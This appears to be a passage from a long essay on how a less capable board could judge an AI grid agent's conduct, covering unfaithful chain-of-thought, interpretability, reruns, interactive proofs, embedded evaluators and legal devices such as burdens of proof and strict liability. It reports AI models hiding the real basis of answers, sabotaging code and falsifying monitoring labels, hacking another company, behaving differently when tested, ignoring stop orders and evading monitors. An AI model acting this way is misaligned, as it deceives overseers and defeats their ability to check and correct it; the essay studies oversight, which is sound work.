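Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and the grid board would want to read it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) argues that such text is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining how a model reached its answer. In one experiment it discusses, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Barez and colleagues also describe models that make a mistake in one written step and use the correct figure in the next without acknowledging the correction, so the answer evidently came from a different calculation than the one written down.

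An agent's written reasoning can still be good evidence against it. If the agent wrote that it had not checked whether disconnecting a factory would be enough, the board has little reason to doubt it. Reasoning that looks careful is much weaker evidence that the agent was careful. Written reasoning is probably most informative on problems the model cannot solve without writing down intermediate steps, because those steps must then contain some of the reasoning that produced the answer.

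However, models need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to, so the most capable agents are leaving a less complete record for reviewers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

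### Internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal calculations directly. Lindsey, who works on this at Anthropic, writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which the grid board also wants to know. His team used to aim for a full account of how a model works, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

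One such tool, the Jacobian lens, produces words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate ideas a model uses to reach an answer. It does this partly by discarding groups of calculations that give poor readings and filtering out spurious words. The results are preliminary, and their team asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

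With a tool like this, the board might learn that "blackout" was prominent in the agent's calculations at 6:40, or that it was absent and something like "audit" was there instead. Either finding would be useful, but a list of concepts does not show how likely the agent thought a blackout was, and Hand's formula depends on that probability. The board would also have trouble telling how often the tool is wrong. Researchers can test it on models in which they have planted a known thought, but they have no independent record of what a model was thinking in ordinary use. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

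### Logs, outcomes and running the agent again

System logs are better evidence of what the agent did than of why. A log of commands can show that the agent disconnected 40,000 homes at 6:40 and never contacted the neighbouring region. But agents can sometimes influence this evidence too. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels used to monitor AI, among other things.

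Investigators already review agents' conduct after the fact. In October 2026, Anthropic announced on its *Alignment* page a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These reviews mostly concern conduct that people can recognise as wrong once they know about it, such as breaking into another company, even if they are less skilled at hacking than the agent.

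The outcome is useful when somebody can measure it, as Epoch AI did with its training methods, but it doesn't help the grid board.

If the operator saved the exact version of the agent, the board can also give it that evening's readings again and see what it does, which no court can do with a surgeon. It can then change one reading at a time. Suppose the agent reported that it disconnected the homes because line 14 was overheating. The board can test this without a theory of how the agent thinks. It runs the agent 20 times with the original readings, and the agent disconnects the homes 19 times. It then runs the agent 20 times with line 14 at a normal temperature. If the agent disconnects the homes only twice, the overheating probably did influence the decision. If it still disconnects them 18 times, line 14 was not the deciding reason.

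This kind of test can mislead the board. The agent may have had two good reasons, either of which would have been enough, so removing one changes nothing. A normal temperature on a heavily loaded line might look like a broken sensor, and the agent might respond to the apparent fault instead. Like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If the board avoids these problems, it learns which facts influenced the agent, but not whether they should have influenced it.

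### Where a weak reviewer can check a strong agent

In mathematics, people can confirm results that they could not have found and may not understand. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November post by the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

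Lean is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A reviewer who trusts Lean only has to check that the theorem statement means what the paper claims, even though the proof can be thousands of lines long and rest on ideas that no person has had before. Roughly 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts have no Lean proof, so reviewers have to follow those arguments themselves, at least until somebody writes the code.

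Computer scientists have shown that a weak reviewer can sometimes judge a claim well without reading the whole argument for it. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weak verifier questions it. The verifier should accept a true claim with high probability if the prover cooperates, and should accept a false one only rarely, whatever the prover does. A board would value the second guarantee more, because it holds even if the prover is dishonest and far more intelligent than the verifier.

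A simple example is Freivalds' check. Suppose a prover claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and gives the answer *C*. Repeating the work in the usual way takes about a billion multiplications. The verifier can check it with about three million:

1. After the prover has committed to *C*, the verifier picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones.
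2. The verifier multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result.
3. The verifier multiplies *C* by *r* and compares. If the two results differ, *C* is wrong.

If *C* contains an error, one of the random digits multiplies it. Whatever the other digits are, at most one of the two possible values of that digit can hide the error. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five separate checks. Being more intelligent doesn't help the prover, because the prover cannot know *r* in advance.

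Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt interactive proofs to a person questioning an AI system. The person rejects a claim as soon as a check fails, accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the rounds run out first. Unlike the classical theory, their model allows the person to make mistakes and the AI to give inadequate answers to fair questions. If the person judges correctly 98% of the time and the AI answers adequately 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is about 82% when acceptance takes five checks, but only about 45% when it takes twenty. A longer review is therefore not always better, because extra checks lower the chance of accepting a true claim even as they raise the chance of rejecting a false one.

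The guarantee against false claims also requires each check to have a known chance of exposing an error. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an organiser tests a conference schedule for conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. A random sample can easily miss a single fault, as with the grid agent's sensor readings. Freivalds' check works better because every entry in the table affects the test.

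Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a human board could carry out the checks.

### Why "reasonable" has no certificate

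The grid agent could not offer a proof of this kind that its decision was reasonable. Zhang and colleagues consider only statements that are definitely true or definitely false, and "the disconnection was reasonable" may be neither. Someone would first have to define "reasonable" precisely enough for a computer to check. That definition would be a rule, and the operator issued a standard because a good rule was too hard to write.

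Mathematicians face a small version of this problem when they check that a formal theorem matches the informal claim. They usually agree on what the informal claim means, so a careful reader can settle whether the two match. In a dispute about reasonable conduct, the two sides often disagree about what "reasonable" means.

However, the board can ask for proof of narrower claims. It can test a proposed rerouting plan in simulation, and the agent may even be able to prove that no better plan existed. In simplified models that treat the grid as a set of linear equations and limits, the agent can use a standard mathematical result to give each limit a weight, so that the weighted sum proves that any safe plan would have cut off at least, say, 39,000 homes. The board can check the weights using only arithmetic, even if they are hard to find. This would largely solve the problem with the human-level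 benchmark, which excuses an agent for missing a plan that no person could have found.

A proof like this is only as reliable as the grid model and readings it uses. It would show that no better plan existed if demand was going to rise as forecast, but the board would still have to judge whether the forecast was sensible and how large a risk of a regional blackout justifies cutting off anyone's heating. The board would have far less to judge than without the proof, and more of what remained would be about values, where it is at less of a disadvantage.

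### Examiners inside the laboratories

Outsiders can't use most of this evidence without the developer's help, because the developer may be the only one who can inspect the agent's internal activity, restore an old version or release its unedited reasoning. In autumn 2026, two leading laboratories began to let outside examiners work inside them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or criminals. Examiners can instead see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic expects them to be expert and independent, which rules out owning shares in the company.

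Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for evaluators to work inside AI developers. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as examiners in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's access at Anthropic, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,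 reports that the company has no veto.

| Examiner | What it may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff work in the offices with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | For four months, six staff can use selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent support |
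| Transluce at OpenAI | For six weeks, staff can use a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

Critics think OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that none of the examiners can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, who can tell examiners what they are missing. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the examiners.

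The examiners can at least disclose what restricted them. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo Research can tell readers so. These disclosures help, but readers cannot assume the worst about each redaction, since companies also have innocent reasons for keeping secrets.

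METR's work at Anthropic shows that examiners can disagree with their host. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned changes in response. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

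METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it, so wider access would not have removed the uncertainty.

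These examiners mostly look for bad faith and failed safeguards. Apollo Research, for instance, is investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's control and whether anyone would notice. A grid agent could pass that examination and still have been careless on a winter evening. To judge whether it was careless, the examiners would need to know the grid, but their expertise is in AI. They could still tell the board whether it was rerunning the same version of the agent that was in charge that evening, and whether the operator had handed over all of the agent's written reasoning.

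## Burdens of proof, strict liability and other substitutes for judging fault

The board has to decide the case even if the operator does not hand over all of the agent's written reasoning. Courts decide such cases with a burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the matter is not proved. In England, placing the burden on the wrong side helped to convict hundreds of innocent people.

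### The Horizon presumption

Around 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran many of the branches had to repay any shortfall the system showed. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not, and the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, treated these apparent shortfalls as theft. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, which is about a sevenfold rise in the yearly number. Each court saw only the defendant before it, not the total that might have led it to suspect the software.

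The courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right". Section 69 of a 1984 Act had previously required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had been operating properly, or that any faults had not affected the output, as Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the requirement repealed because prosecutions might fail on a technicality. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

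The presumption that computers work properly can be true of computers in general but false in most cases that reach a court. Suppose that in one year a system keeps correct accounts in 99.7% of 10,000 branches and shows a false shortfall in the other 30, while 20 subpostmasters steal. System errors then account for 30 of the 50 shortfalls, or 60%.

A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for about £26,000. He had no lawyer at the trial, and in January 2007 the judge held that he had to prove the accounts wrong. He lost and faced a bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

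In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), about 550 subpostmasters sued together and could afford a computer expert because a company that funds lawsuits backed them. They also obtained thousands of entries from Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first said it did not control. A former Fujitsu engineer testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to the lawyers and the funder. Parliament quashed convictions en masse in May 2024.

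*Bates* is encouraging in one respect, because Fraser could judge the accounting system without being able to build one. He could read what engineers had written while trying to repair it and hear two experts argue about it. But human engineers had already noticed the faults and written them down. If an AI agent makes mistakes that nobody notices, there will be no such log for a court to order disclosed.

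Reform has been slow. Chakrabarti's amendment would have restored section 69, but she withdrew it in February 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, when the Lords debated the subject again on 10 March, peers complained that the government's plan to change court procedure would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer glitch without proper access to the system. Lord Beamish described related cases involving Capture, an earlier Post Office system. The Post Office had told him that it held no information about Capture, yet it was opposing the first Capture appeal, brought on behalf of a defendant who had since died.

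The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show why officials hesitate. Members worried about "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove in every case that a computer was working. They approved a narrower change for ministers to discuss with the peers, and the *1 May 2026 agenda* places it in Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay. The committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October, but they do not amend Part 20, so the presumption remains in force years after the scandal.

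The committee's worry is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now involves a phone record, a card payment or a breath test. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes that the prosecution bear the burden and that complex probabilistic systems such as AI get more scrutiny than regulated devices that follow fixed rules. That seems better than treating all computers alike. But section 69 alone might not have saved the subpostmasters. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective with no technical training vouch for a shop's tills, and the Post Office could presumably have found somebody to vouch for Horizon.

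### What moving the burden changes

The grid board could instead count every gap in the evidence against the agent. This shifts the losses from mistakes from the households to the operator, but doesn't necessarily improve conduct. Suppose the evidence settles 60% of cases correctly and leaves 40% unproved, whether the agent behaved well or badly. If the households bear the burden of proof, the board clears the agent in every unproved case, so *p* is 40% and *q* is zero. If the agent bears it, *p* is zero and *q* is 40%. The deterrence condition depends only on the sum of *p* and *q*, so the necessary penalty is 1.67 times the gain either way.

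Moving the burden of proof improves conduct when it changes what evidence exists. If careful agents respond by keeping better records, and only 10% of them still cannot prove their case, the necessary penalty falls to 1.11 times the gain. But if careless agents respond too, and half of them produce records that convince the board, then *p* is 50% and *q* is 10%, and the penalty has to be 2.5 times the gain, which is more than before the burden moved. Putting the burden on the party that holds the evidence therefore works best when that party can hide it but cannot easily forge it.

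### Accidents that need an explanation

Courts have long made exceptions for injured people who cannot know what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man in a Liverpool street. He could not say what anyone inside had done, but the court held that the dealer had to explain the accident. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". American courts generally ask whether such accidents ordinarily happen only when somebody is careless, and whether the defendant was in control. If both are true, most courts allow the jury to infer carelessness but do not require it to.

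The adjudicator doesn't need to know what happened in the warehouse, but does need to know how often careful people have such accidents. Suppose 5% of flour dealers are careless, and that a careless dealer drops a barrel into the street one day in a thousand and a careful dealer one day in a million. After a barrel falls, there is a 98% chance that the dealer was careless. Now suppose 5% of grid agents are careless, and that a careless agent disconnects homes three times a winter and a careful agent twice. A disconnection raises the chance that the agent was careless from 5% to only about 7%.

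Jurors know from ordinary life that barrels don't fall out of windows by themselves. The board has no comparable experience of grid agents, and a wider capability gap makes that experience harder to get. The board could use *res ipsa* for crude failures, such as cutting off a hospital while leaving an industrial estate connected. For an ordinary disconnection, it would first have to find out how often good agents disconnect homes, and the agent under review may be the only source of those figures.

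*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) extended the doctrine to a case with several possible culprits. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed at a California hospital and woke with a pain in his shoulder, which later became partly paralysed. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone responsible for his body or the equipment could be called on to explain the injury. At the second trial, the staff present at the time said they had seen nothing unusual, but the judge still found against them.

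This puts pressure on colleagues who might protect one another, but it produces information only if at least one of them has it. Otherwise, it makes some innocent people pay. With AI, perhaps nobody knows what happened. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one firm develops the model, another adapts it and a third uses it. Each may keep what it knows confidential, and some failures arise only from the way the parts interact. If the board threatened to hold all three firms responsible for the disconnection, they would have a strong reason to share records in future, but the board might still not learn what happened that evening.

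### Records that have disappeared

When a party loses records, a court can assume the records would have hurt its case. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this for electronic information. It applies when a party should have kept the information for a current or likely lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before telling jurors to presume it was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the party.

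Before 2015, some courts drew this inference from mere negligence. The drafters of the present rule rejected that approach because someone who loses a file carelessly may well have lost something that would have helped their own case. Careless losses are indeed weaker evidence, but requiring intent suits the grid case badly. If the agent deleted a log without instructions, it is unclear whose intent would count, and the board would have to work out why the agent did so, which is among the hardest things to establish about an AI system. The court must also decide whether the party took "reasonable steps", so the rule relies on a reasonableness standard even though it was meant to help when such a standard is hard to apply.

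Rule 37(e) is also little use against an agent that never saved the readings, since it punishes losing records, not failing to create them. The operator can solve this by specifying before the winter which readings the agent must save and send to an outside archive. The board would then only have to check whether a file had arrived, and it could hold the operator responsible for a missing one without proving intent. The argument that silence reveals bad news would also be stronger, because files would rarely be missing for innocent reasons.

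### The European Union's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) combines several of these devices. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective, which roughly means less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

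Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present the evidence in a form that is easy to access and understand. This could help a judge who would otherwise receive millions of sensor readings, but the manufacturer may then write the explanation and so choose what to include and how to arrange it.

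Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume what the claimant would normally have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
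- It presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite the disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

Suppose an elderly man falls seriously ill from cold after the grid agent cuts off power to his home, and he sues the agent's manufacturer. If the manufacturer withholds the logs after a court order, the judge can presume a defect without understanding them. If the manufacturer hands over everything and nobody can follow it, the judge can easily see that proof is excessively difficult. But the man must still show that a defect is likely, which is much the same question he could not answer before. As the capability gap widens, a court will more readily accept that proof is too difficult, but it will also find it harder to judge whether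 a defect is likely.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it marketed or last controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence could excuse mistakes that only the agent could recognise.

The Commission had planned a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, but abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). A household trying to prove that the operator used the agent carelessly, rather than that the product was defective, will therefore depend on its own country's rules of evidence.

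### Strict liability

Strict liability is responsibility for harm caused, whether or not the conduct was reasonable. Its best-known defence in American law is Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), which the California Supreme Court decided a few months before *Ybarra*. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. Most of the judges upheld her award under *res ipsa loquitur*. Traynor agreed with the result but called it "needlessly circuitous" to base the award on negligence while in effect holding the company liable without it.

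Traynor argued that the manufacturer could do most to prevent accidents from defective products and could insure against the rest, spreading the cost over its customers. He also argued that an injured person could hardly refute the manufacturer's evidence about its own methods, because she knew less about the process. In 1963 his court adopted strict liability for defective products.

The economic argument for strict liability is that the court no longer needs to know what reasonable care would have been. In the earlier example, care and harm together cost $100,000 with low care, $70,000 with medium care and $74,000 with high care. A party that must pay for all the harm bears the full cost itself, so it chooses medium care even if the judge doesn't know that medium care is best. The judge only has to find out who caused the harm and how much it cost.

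Strict liability for defective products does not completely free courts from judging conduct. Courts can identify a badly made bottle by comparing it with the manufacturer's own design. But when a plaintiff claims that the design itself was defective, most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings back the question of reasonableness. An AI agent's mistakes usually look more like design defects, because its developer trained it and has no blueprint of the correct decision in each situation. To avoid that question, the law would have to hold the developer or operator liable for harm whether or not the agent was defective.

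The board could come close to that. Suppose the operator pays $20 for each household that loses power for an hour, and $200 million for a regional blackout, whatever the reason. Disconnecting 40,000 homes for an hour then costs the operator a certain $800,000, while leaving them connected risks a payment of $200 million. Disconnecting them is worthwhile to the operator if the chance of a blackout exceeds 1 in 250, which is also the threshold in Hand's formula. The board never has to estimate that chance. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, already adjusts the income of local network companies according to how many customers lose power and for how long.

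The operator has to pay for both disconnections and blackouts, because it would risk blackouts if it paid only for disconnections and would disconnect homes too readily if it paid only for blackouts.

#### What payment cannot do

The operator cannot pay more than it owns. If it owns only $40 million, a blackout can cost it no more than that, so it will disconnect homes only if the chance of a blackout exceeds 1 in 50. It will therefore risk a blackout whenever the chance is between 1 in 250 and 1 in 50. Kierans and colleagues make a similar point about American nuclear power, where a 1957 law caps what the industry must pay for an accident. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the accident itself.

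In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers strictly liable by treating the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts already treat blasting with explosives. He would also require developers to carry insurance, and would let courts award extra damages after near misses, meaning cases of limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

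Suppose an AI system ignores an order to stop and does $1 million of damage. The same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, of which the developer could have paid only $10 billion. The damage beyond what the developer could have paid averages $99 million for each failure of this kind. A court following Weil's approach would add about that much in punitive damages to the $1 million, so the developer would pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement here. The Supreme Court has also suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they would be about 99 times.

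The idea is attractive because society gets some deterrence while the developer still exists to pay. But someone has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the extra damages should be $990 million, and if it is 1 in 100,000, they should be $9.9 million. Strict liability frees the court from estimating a probability, but penalties for near misses require such an estimate again, with very little experience to base it on.

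Near misses are also easier to hide than catastrophes, and a developer has a strong reason not to look for them if each one costs it $99 million. Reed and colleagues describe this problem in regulation generally, where a firm that monitors closely creates evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty. Weil's penalties would probably work better with a discount for developers who report their own near misses.

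Even ordinary strict liability depends on people being able to see and trace the harm. Suppose the operator pays for only 40% of the harm it does, because the rest is too scattered for anyone to attribute. In the example above, low care would then cost it $40,000 and medium care $46,000, so it would choose low care. This weakness is serious for AI, where much of the harm could be slightly worse outcomes for millions of people. If the operator paid for every disconnection, the 38,000 homes that lost heating needlessly would count, but a death from cold a week later might not.

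Critics also worry that strict liability will discourage innovation. A developer that pays for every harm but receives only part of the benefit may withhold a system that would do more good than damage. For example, a hospital's AI might prevent ten deaths for each one it causes, but the developer would have to pay for that death without being rewarded for the lives saved. This objection is stronger for medicine than for systems that mostly benefit their buyers, because those buyers can pay a higher price.

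Strict liability may also weaken developers' reason to document safety work. Kierans and colleagues argue that responsible developers reduce their exposure to liability by keeping thorough records, and they cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry. In court, records reduce liability when care is a defence. A developer that must pay regardless has less use for proof that it was careful, unless an insurer offers a lower premium in return. The insurer must then judge how risky the agent is, even though it is also less capable than the agent, but it has its own money at stake.

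A fine also falls on the company, not on the AI agent, which has no property and may not care about its developer's finances. To change the agent's behavior, the developer has to train it better or limit it more tightly. A developer that doesn't know how to make the agent safer can only pay the fine or withdraw the agent. That may be the right result, but it is much cruder than the economic argument implies.

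Strict duties can also become less strict in practice. Reed and colleagues give the example of European data protection law, which makes an organisation answerable for results. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this argument. Reed and colleagues also find, however, that regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed official guidance or had suitable controls. A duty that looks absolute can therefore become something like "due diligence", which the adjudicator must assess by judging conduct again.

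### Supervision while the agent acts

Reed and colleagues would rather intervene before harm occurs. They think review after the event is becoming ineffective for autonomous AI, partly because an agent may not repeat a mistake in the same way, so regulators learn little from each one. They want reviewers to have access to logs and test results while the system is running, clear ways to escalate problems and perhaps the power to suspend the system. AI systems would do most of this supervision because humans could not do it fast enough. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommends that the regulator develop such a system.

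This has advantages over the grid board. A supervisor that examines a disconnection before it happens does not know the outcome, so hindsight cannot bias its judgment. It can also prevent a mistake instead of assigning blame afterward. A supervisor connected to several companies could notice that all their agents were making the same mistake, which any single company might miss.

Because most actions are harmless, even an accurate supervisor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which one is seriously wrong, and the supervisor catches 95% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day for roughly one real one. A human who needed 15 minutes to examine each alarm would need about 25 hours to get through a day's alarms. The supervisor would therefore have to decide nearly everything itself.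 To decide whether to let the agent disconnect 40,000 homes, for example, it would need its own idea of what was reasonable.

Reed and colleagues do not say who would review the supervisor. If people review it afterwards, they face much the same capability gap, with another AI system between them and the grid. If another AI system reviews it, somebody has to review that system too. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that training may teach agents to evade monitoring. In their research, which Microsoft funded, they also suggest that only the staff of the major AI companies may have the expertise to analyse risks across a whole sector, and that regulation might therefore require those companies to do it. The companies would then carry out a good part of the review of their own conduct.

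The regress is less severe if the supervisor has a narrower job than the agent. A program that blocks any disconnection of a hospital needs far less skill than an agent that runs a grid, and people can test it thoroughly. The more discretion the supervisor has, the more it needs the agent's abilities, and the harder it is to check. The supervisor's interventions also destroy some of the evidence needed to check it. If it blocks a disconnection and the lights stay on, the board can see that the block was right, but if it allows a needless disconnection, the board must again work out whether the disconnection was necessary.

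### Rules for acts that nobody can undo

For some acts, the operator may do better to replace the standard with a narrow rule. The choice between rules and standards usually depends on the costs of drafting and review, but irreversible damage is a further reason to prefer a rule. Review after the fact can lead to compensation for a household left without heating for an hour, and it can change how the agent behaves next time, but it cannot undo a death or recover records when the agent has deleted the only copy.

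The grid's large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, are an example. Suppose the agent could avoid cutting off 40,000 homes by overloading one of them for an hour. This would save the households $800,000 but might destroy the transformer, at a total cost of $100 million. Overloading it is a mistake if the chance of destroying it exceeds 1 in 125. The operator's engineers may be unable to calculate the chance on a given evening, but if they think it would usually be higher than that, they can forbid any load above a fixed limit. Afterwards the board only has to check the metered load to see whether the agent exceeded the limit.

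The people who write such a rule need to know roughly how much worse a mistake would be than a missed opportunity, but they don't have to assess the agent's reasoning. They accept that the rule will sometimes give the wrong result. For example, 40,000 homes will lose power on an evening when the agent knows that the transformer would survive but nobody else can be sure of it.

Deciding which acts belong on the list is harder. Even an hour's disconnection can do irreversible harm, since a patient whose breathing machine stops may die within minutes. Doing nothing can also do irreversible harm if a blackout follows, so a rule that forbids all drastic action would be dangerous too. And an agent can obey every limit while its permitted actions add up to the result that the limits were meant to prevent. For example, it might run ten transformers just below their limits until all of them wear out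 early. If the operator responds by forbidding anything with an equivalent effect, the board again has to interpret a standard.

Narrow rules are still the strongest substitute where a few acts cause most of the permanent damage and an outsider can see whether the agent committed them. They also combine well with the other substitutes. For example, the operator could set limits for transformers and hospitals, pay for every hour that homes go without power, and answer for any file missing from the outside archive. The board would then need to judge reasonableness only for everything else.

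### The devices compared

| Device | What the adjudicator must know | What the reviewed party can still manipulate | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption that the computer worked | Whether the other side's evidence of a fault is good enough | Access to error logs | The party with the evidence has no reason to produce it |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | How often careful parties have such accidents | Figures on past accidents; the explanation it offers | Careful parties have them almost as often as careless ones |
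| *Ybarra* | Who was in control, and whether the injury was unusual | A story agreed with the others | Nobody in the group knows what happened |
| Rule 37(e) | Whether someone should have kept the records, took reasonable steps and intended the loss | Which records it makes in the first place | Intent is unclear, or the records never existed |
| Disclosure under Article 9 | Whether the claim is plausible and the request proportionate | How it selects and explains the evidence | Nobody can understand what it discloses |
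| Presumptions under Article 10 | Whether proof is too difficult, and whether a defect or causation is likely | Evidence used to rebut the presumption | The court cannot tell what is likely |
| Strict liability | Who caused the harm and what it cost | Whether harm becomes visible; how much money it has to pay with | Harm is scattered, hidden or larger than it can pay |
| Penalties for near misses | How likely a catastrophe was | Whether anyone hears of the near miss | Estimates differ by factors of ten or more |
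| Supervision by AI in real time | Whether the supervisor is reliable | What the supervisor sees; ways round its checks | Nobody can check the supervisor |
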